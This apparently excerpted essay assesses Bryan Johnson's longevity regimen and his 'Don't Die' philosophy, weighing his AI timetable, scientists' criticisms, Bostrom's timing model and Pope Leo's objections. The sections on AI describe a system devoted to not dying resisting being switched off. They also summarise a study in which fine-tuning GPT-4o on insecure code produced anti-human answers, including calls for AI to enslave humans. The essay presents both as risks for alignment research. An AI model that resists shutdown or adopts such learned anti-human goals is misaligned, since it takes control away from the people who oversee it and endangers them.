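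The same reasoning counts against much of what made Johnson famous. Somebody who expects a remedy for ageing within a few decades has unusually strong reasons to avoid risky experiments now, because he would lose more years to a fatal mistake than someone who expects to die at 85. Yet Johnson took rapamycin, a drug that suppresses the immune system and extends the lives of mice, from 2019 until September 2024. He stopped after skin infections, high blood sugar, abnormal blood fats and a raised resting heart rate, according to Scientific American. In the December 2025 post quoted by Royle, he wrote, "Yes, we'll make mistakes. Hopefully they won't be fatal."

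### What his own body can show

Johnson and his team accept that randomised trials are the best way to test a single treatment, but they told *Nature* that they "regard n-of-1 measurement as the next frontier". An n-of-1 study has one participant. Doctors sometimes run such studies by starting and stopping a treatment to see whether a symptom, such as pain, changes with it. This method cannot work for lifespan, because nobody can live the same decades both with and without the regimen. Johnson says he has collected 4.2 billion data points on his health in five years, but they do not show how he would have fared without the regimen.

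Johnson's experiments with plasma, the liquid part of blood, show how hard it is to tell whether a treatment slows ageing. In *I Dined with Bryan Johnson and Didn't Die*, an undated interview, he said that he had received six infusions, five from one donor and one from his son, and that his team found no change in his biomarkers. After his father had a single treatment with Johnson's plasma, DunedinPACE, a biological clock that estimates how fast someone is ageing, put his father's pace at that of a 46-year-old instead of a 71-year-old. The change is remarkable, but it comes from one person and one clock, and replacing part of a man's blood may alter a blood test without making him younger. The FDA has warned that such infusions have no proven clinical benefit and carry risks (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Bryan Johnson's Rx for immortality*).

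Johnson also said in the interview that an experimental gene therapy had lowered his pace of ageing from 0.7 to 0.64, where 1 means one biological year per calendar year. Even if the lower figure is accurate, he is still ageing. At that pace, six years would add almost four biological years, which is hard to reconcile with his claim to have added none.

On 30 June 2026, Johnson disclosed that doctors had diagnosed him in May with autoimmune gastritis, in which the immune system attacks the stomach lining. His levels of ferritin, a protein that stores iron, had been low for 11 years, and he said that he and his doctors had "explained away" the readings by his plant-based diet and training, according to AsiaOne's *Biohacker who wants to live forever reveals he has autoimmune disease* (2026). He told critics that the condition had begun more than 20 years earlier and would be "a lot worse" if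 he had not looked after himself, as Landymore reports in *Bryan Johnson Spent Tens of Millions Trying Not to Die* (2026).

He may be right, but there is no control case to compare him with. The disease affects between 0.5% and 4.5% of adults, so his having it doesn't show that the regimen failed, let alone that it caused the illness. The missed clue matters more, because it was an ordinary blood value that his team had already noticed. More measurements would not have helped unless someone interpreted that one correctly. AI might one day be better at interpreting such results, but for now, Johnson told Mills, AIs "make really stupid mistakes all the time" and he would "never trust my health to an AI".

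He can be just as frank about longevity treatments. When Mills asked which ones seemed like snake oil, he said "Basically everything on social media". Mills pointed out that this included Johnson, who agreed, saying "I've done this for years. Most things don't work." That is an awkward admission, because his company charges up to $1 million a year for longevity care. His commercial interest is a reason to want evidence from people who are not selling anything, though it doesn't make him wrong about AI.

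### What scientists say about him

Most of what ageing researchers have said about Johnson concerns his regimen, and the remarks quoted here do not address AI. Andrew Steele, a longevity researcher and author, told *Fortune* in 2023 that "you just can't exercise your way to living to 100", because so much depends on genes. Barzilai met Johnson at a conference and thought that he "looked sick", according to a *Time* article quoted in Skepchick's *Bryan Johnson is Going to Die (Sorry)*. By 2026 Barzilai was somewhat kinder, telling *Nature* that Johnson's choices were "based on biology but not on clinical evidence" and that "Science is not on n = 1."

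Pinchas Cohen, dean of the gerontology school at the University of Southern California, made a broader objection in the same *Time* article: "Death is not optional; it's written into our genes." If that were true, it would defeat Johnson's claim whatever AI could do. But Skepchick, which is critical of Johnson, also cites a review from Barzilai's institution that finds overwhelming evidence for a limit to lifespan but denies that the limit is hard. Even if genes did programme death, the review argues, a mutation could occasionally switch the programme off. A treatment might then be able to do the same.

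David Gems, who has studied the biology of ageing since the early 1990s, comes closer to addressing Johnson's larger ambition. He told *Nature* that technology entrepreneurs suffer from hubris and think their success means "they could beat ageing". His criticism of their psychology may be fair, but it doesn't address what AI can do. Verdin answers the argument from exponential progress in AI, although he was responding to Diamandis.

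Johnson says his critics "don't even understand my vision". He was talking about people who tell him how to spend his money, but the reply also partly applies to scientists who discuss only his regimen, because he could be wrong about every pill he takes and still be right about AI. For the same reason, his good test results are not evidence that AI will defeat ageing by 2039 or any other date.

The reply works less well as a reason not to fund trials, whose findings he told Axios would be "insignificant in the grand scheme of things". If the plan is to keep people alive until AI delivers something better, it would be important to know whether an existing drug can give them a few more years. Steele estimates that a proper trial of rapamycin in healthy adults would cost $50 million to $100 million, which some of the wealthiest longevity enthusiasts could easily afford.

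## AI as both the cure and the danger

Johnson's timetable depends on people surviving the arrival of the AI that he expects to cure them, and he does not take this for granted. He told Bankless that AI is "entirely the reason why I'm doing this" and that what people do with it is the only question that now matters. He thinks other worries about a world without ageing can wait, because "the first problem is how do we not die as a species". His claim therefore requires alignment to work at least well enough that AI doesn't kill people before it can help them, a condition that the slogan leaves out.

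### From superintelligence to "Don't Die"

Johnson starts from the premise that humanity is about to create superintelligence, and he thinks nobody can foresee what it will do. He imagines asking *Homo erectus*, an early human species, about the future a million years ago. It would have predicted more foraging and more war, but not atoms, radio or antibiotics, because it had no concepts for them. Johnson suspects that people today are in the same position relative to AI. He therefore looks for an aim that doesn't depend on predicting the future, and settles on the wish not to die right now, which he believes every human shares. He concludes that people should treat existence as "the highest virtue", above profit, status and power, and should align AI with the same aim.

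The example is less comforting than Johnson may intend, because *Homo erectus* is extinct. He also used it to suggest that people should be open to becoming something else, as earlier humans did, which makes it unclear what would count as not dying. He told Mills that he is training AI agents on his brain and personality and is "open to continuation in a variety of forms", although he would strongly prefer to go on as he is. If his body died and an agent went on talking like him, Johnson would still be dead in the ordinary sense.

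The shared wish to live is also too weak to support the argument. Even people who want to live do not always put living first. Parents run into burning houses, and some prisoners starve themselves for a cause. People who want to survive can also disagree about how to do it. Johnson expects some shock, perhaps "a Chernobyl moment", to divide the world into those who choose "die" and those who choose "don't die". His precedent is the start of the Covid pandemic, when everybody's plans stopped within weeks. But as he acknowledged, people were soon fighting about shutdowns and vaccines. Nearly all of them wanted to live, but they disagreed about which measures would keep them alive.

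Giving AI the aim of not dying raises a different problem, because the people who run an AI system need to be able to switch it off. In spring 2025 Johnson told *MIT Technology Review* that communities of AIs could be "instilled with values of conflict resolution" that would not end in the death of a human, an AI or the planet, according to BroBible's *Tech Multimillionaire Who Is Trying To Live Forever Is Starting His Own Religion*. If switching an AI off counts as its death, a system devoted to not dying has a reason to stop people from doing it. AI safety researchers have worried about this for years, because a system can pursue almost any goal better if it keeps running. Johnson came close to the same point on Bankless when he said that a superintelligent being's "only enemy is entropy", the tendency of ordered things to decay, and that it would try to prevent anything that could end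 its existence.

Johnson could avoid this by limiting the aim to human lives. But an AI could keep everyone alive by locking them up, so its developers would also have to tell it about freedom, health and many other things people disagree about. Don't Die was appealing because it seemed to avoid those disagreements.

### Could people teach AI by example?

Johnson proposes that people practise Don't Die "as examples to AI". One of his illustrations is making school lunches healthier, so that society stops feeding children what he calls "die".

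This idea has some merit, though it sounds fanciful. Large language models first learn by predicting enormous quantities of text, most of it written by people, so human example does shape them. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues showed that examples can affect a model's behavior well beyond the subject they cover. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 samples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or anti-human answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humans.

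The experiment also shows why Johnson's plan is unlikely to be enough. Researchers changed the model's behaviour with a few thousand examples they had chosen, and the result surprised them. Social improvements such as better school lunches would reach a model only through text about them. AI companies decide what their models learn from, especially in the last stages of training, so their choices matter far more than how people generally behave.

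A system can also learn what people value without coming to value it, just as a con artist may understand honesty without being honest. Johnson told Bankless that when he was teaching his son to swim, he read that the best method was to show the boy a video of a friend swimming. He was talking about health habits, and the idea is plausible for children because they want to do what their friends do. But nobody yet knows how to give an AI a reliable wish to be like people, and this is a large part of what alignment researchers are trying to achieve.

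### Can he predict an unpredictable future?

Johnson has taken the point about ignorance much further, saying in an ARK Invest interview that humans have "absolutely nothing intelligent to say about the future", and so no legitimate reason for either optimism or pessimism about AI. His reason, given in CEOInterviews' *Bryan Johnson on AI future*, is that the future is "computationally irreducible". The scientist Stephen Wolfram coined the term for processes whose outcome nobody can work out faster than by letting them run. Johnson contrasted this with the orbit of Jupiter, which astronomers can calculate a century ahead.

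This appears to be the same interview in which he said "we are the first generation who won't die". In December 2025, he wrote that "in just the past 24 months" it had become realistic to try to escape death, and he called 2039 a reasonable target (Fortune, 2025). On Bankless he suggested that people in the year 2500 will see our time as when humans worked out that existence was the highest virtue.

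Johnson's premise that nobody can say anything intelligent about the future would apply to his own predictions too, but it is too strong. People can predict that the water in a kettle will boil without calculating the path of every molecule. Similarly, they may have good reasons to think some outcomes are more likely than others even if they can't foresee what a superintelligence would invent.

The best defence of Johnson is that he was setting a target rather than making a forecast. When President Kennedy proposed in 1961 to land a man on the Moon by the end of the decade, he did not know it would happen. It can be rational to aim at something unlikely if success would be valuable enough and little would be lost by trying. This defence fits Johnson's admission that his real objective was to focus people's attention.

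Johnson's claim that the future is unpredictable is compatible with "I'm going to try", but calling the 2039 target "reasonable" requires some view of the odds. If the future were as unpredictable as he says, 2039 would be no more reasonable than 2029 or 2239. "We are the first generation who won't die" is a prediction, not a target. Johnson could consistently say that nobody knows whether ageing can be beaten in time and that it is worth trying anyway. Few people would object to that, though it would probably attract less attention.

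### Trusting an algorithm with his body

Johnson seems to have changed his mind about how far to trust AI with his own health. In the *MIT Technology Review* interview, he said he would be better off letting an algorithm decide his meals, bedtime and workouts, since it "would do a better job of making me happy". He expected AI eventually to "autocomplete our thoughts". In *Technology Review jumps the shark*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes both remarks with dismay. About 18 months later, Johnson told Mills that he would never trust his health to an AI.

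These conflict less than they appear to. The algorithm was largely a routine that Johnson and a team of doctors developed from measurements of his body and published evidence. AI helped process the data, but following a plan that doctors have checked is different from obeying a chatbot. He also told Mills that AIs are in "an in-between state", both brilliant and dumb, so by "never" he probably means "not yet". Still, he sounded more trusting of AI when he looked forward to it completing his thoughts than he did when he spoke to Mills.

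Johnson also told her that his billions of data points had "exceeded the capacity for a human to understand the data", which raises a harder problem. If he is right, his doctors will struggle to check the conclusions an AI draws from them, and he will have to judge its advice by results, which come slowly for ageing. Anyone who wants to align a superintelligence faces the same difficulty on a much larger scale, because they must supervise a system whose reasoning they cannot follow. Johnson has not explained how he will know when an AI is trustworthy enough to treat him.

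### A religion without a plan

Marcus complains mainly that the 2025 interview contains "no discussion of how a new religion would do anything of substance" about the risks of superintelligent AI. Johnson had described Don't Die as a decentralised religion everybody could make their own. BroBible reports that he was experimenting with weekly meetings of eight to 12 people and "playing with the idea that the body is God". Marcus adds that someone who gave himself over to an algorithm seems a poor candidate to lead a resistance to AI.

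The remark about leadership is a little unfair, since letting a computer set one's bedtime doesn't disqualify anyone from having views on AI. But the main complaint is right. A weekly meeting cannot test a model for dangerous behaviour or stop a company from releasing it. A moral movement might help indirectly, by persuading voters to demand new laws. Religious campaigners did this against the slave trade, but they knew which law they wanted.

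Johnson does not appear to have said publicly whether AI development should slow down. On Bankless he called Eliezer Yudkowsky a friend and said that nobody knows whether Yudkowsky is right that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. In an October 2026 interview, when several AI researchers were warning publicly of human extinction, he told Mills that no human "knows enough to make an assessment". She asked whether he was comfortable with a few AI chief executives deciding the fate of the world. Johnson, who is in group chats with some of them, replied that humans have always improvised and "might be able to pull this one off". This is a surprisingly relaxed answer from someone who considers AI the only question that matters. If survival is at stake and nobody knows the odds, there is at least a case for taking more time to find out.

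Delay also has a downside, because people go on dying in the meantime. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without it and 1,400 with it, because rejuvenation would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when x is below about 97%. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%, so the result relies heavily on AI defeating ageing. When Bostrom allows for safety work to reduce the risk over time, the best delay is typically less than ten years. He counts only the interests of people now alive,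 not those of people who would never be born if humanity died out. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom regards the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares want a global ban on advanced AI. They and Bostrom all want people now alive to survive, but they reach opposite conclusions, mainly because they disagree about the risk. "Don't Die" cannot settle that dispute, since both sides accept it.

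### Who would hold power

Even if AI were safe and ended ageing, long lives might entrench people who were already powerful. One of the Bankless hosts asked what would happen if Vladimir Putin never died, or if Warren Buffett's investments compounded for thousands of years. The other host imagined people with edited genes and brain implants living like gods beside an underclass of ordinary humans. UnHerd raises a similar worry, that elites are already preparing to live for a very long time whether or not anyone else does.

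Johnson called this "a societal engineering problem" and "very easy" compared with other problems. He suggested term limits for people in office and a periodic tax on large fortunes to replace the taxes governments now collect at death. He also said that societies tend to overthrow rulers who won't leave, and that rejuvenation might make old people open-minded again. Besides, AI might hold much of the power by then, but that isn't reassuring.

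The tax could work, but it would have to be heavy. Suppose someone invests $1 million at 5% a year after inflation and spends none of it. After 200 years they have about $17.3 billion. Taxing the fortune every 40 years at 40%, the top rate of the American estate tax, would cut this to about $1.3 billion. To bring the fortune back to $1 million each time, the government would have to take about 86%. In fairness to Johnson, families can already pass on wealth that compounds this way, although heirs tend to divide and spend it.

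Term limits are a weaker answer to the question about Putin. Russia had them, and constitutional changes in 2020 allowed him to stay until 2036. Term limits restrain rulers who respect the law, but death also removes those who don't. Even death doesn't always bring change, since three generations of the Kim family have ruled North Korea. One host objected that problems like these are the hardest and cause wars, and he seems right. Johnson's better reply was that he would rather face them than be dead. Letting everyone grow old and die does extraordinary harm for the sake of removing a few tyrants.

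Johnson had less to say about the predicted underclass. He told the host that the prediction assumed people with new technology would still pursue wealth, status and power as they do today, and that a different morality might lead to a different outcome. Perhaps it would, but people who couldn't afford treatment would be relying on the rich to adopt that morality.

### The Pope's objection

Pope Leo XIV criticised the pursuit of immortality partly on these grounds when he spoke at a Catholic university in Chiclayo, Peru, on 13 November 2026. In the Vatican's text, *Apostolic Journey to Peru* (Leo XIV, 2026), he warns that technology "is not always neutral" because it can carry the interests and ambitions of those who control it. He says "the most deadly risk" is submission to the "technocratic paradigm", which reduces reality to material data and treats efficiency as the supreme value. *Pope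 Leo at Catholic university in Peru* (O'Connell, 2026) reports that he also warned against confusing scientific progress with "a privilege reserved for millionaires seeking immortality" when whole populations are poor and oppressed. Leo did not name Johnson or anyone else.

A cheap treatment that reached everyone would answer the complaint about privilege, but Leo had another objection that would apply even if the treatment were free. He said that "a limitation is not a manufacturing defect" but the condition of human grandeur (Hale, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV Takes On Silicon Valley’s Immortality Dream in Chiclayo*). Two weeks later, the Vatican announced that his message for Lent in 2027 would be about embracing fragility, which it described as "not a matter of resignation" but of safeguarding humanity (Stanton, 2026, *Pope Leo's Lent warning cites landmark AI teaching*).

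The Church supports medicine, and Hale notes that Leo himself had surgery for lung cancer a month before the speech. Ageing is the main risk factor for most cancers, so it is hard to see why treating the tumour would respect human limits while treating the ageing that led to it would not. Leo could reply that he objects to refusing to accept mortality at all, not to any particular treatment. That objection would apply to the man who answered "No" when Weiss asked whether he would die, but not obviously to a patient who took the same drug to stay well for longer.

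Johnson regards heaven and reincarnation as products that help people cope with a death they cannot avoid. That might explain why people believe in them, but it doesn't answer Leo, because limits might still give a life some of its value even if ageing were curable. Both men complain that modern society puts other things above human life, but they disagree about death. Johnson's philosophy assumes that death is opposed to life, while Leo said in December 2025 that the resurrection of Christ "reveals to us that death is not opposed to life", according to Catholic News Agency (2025).
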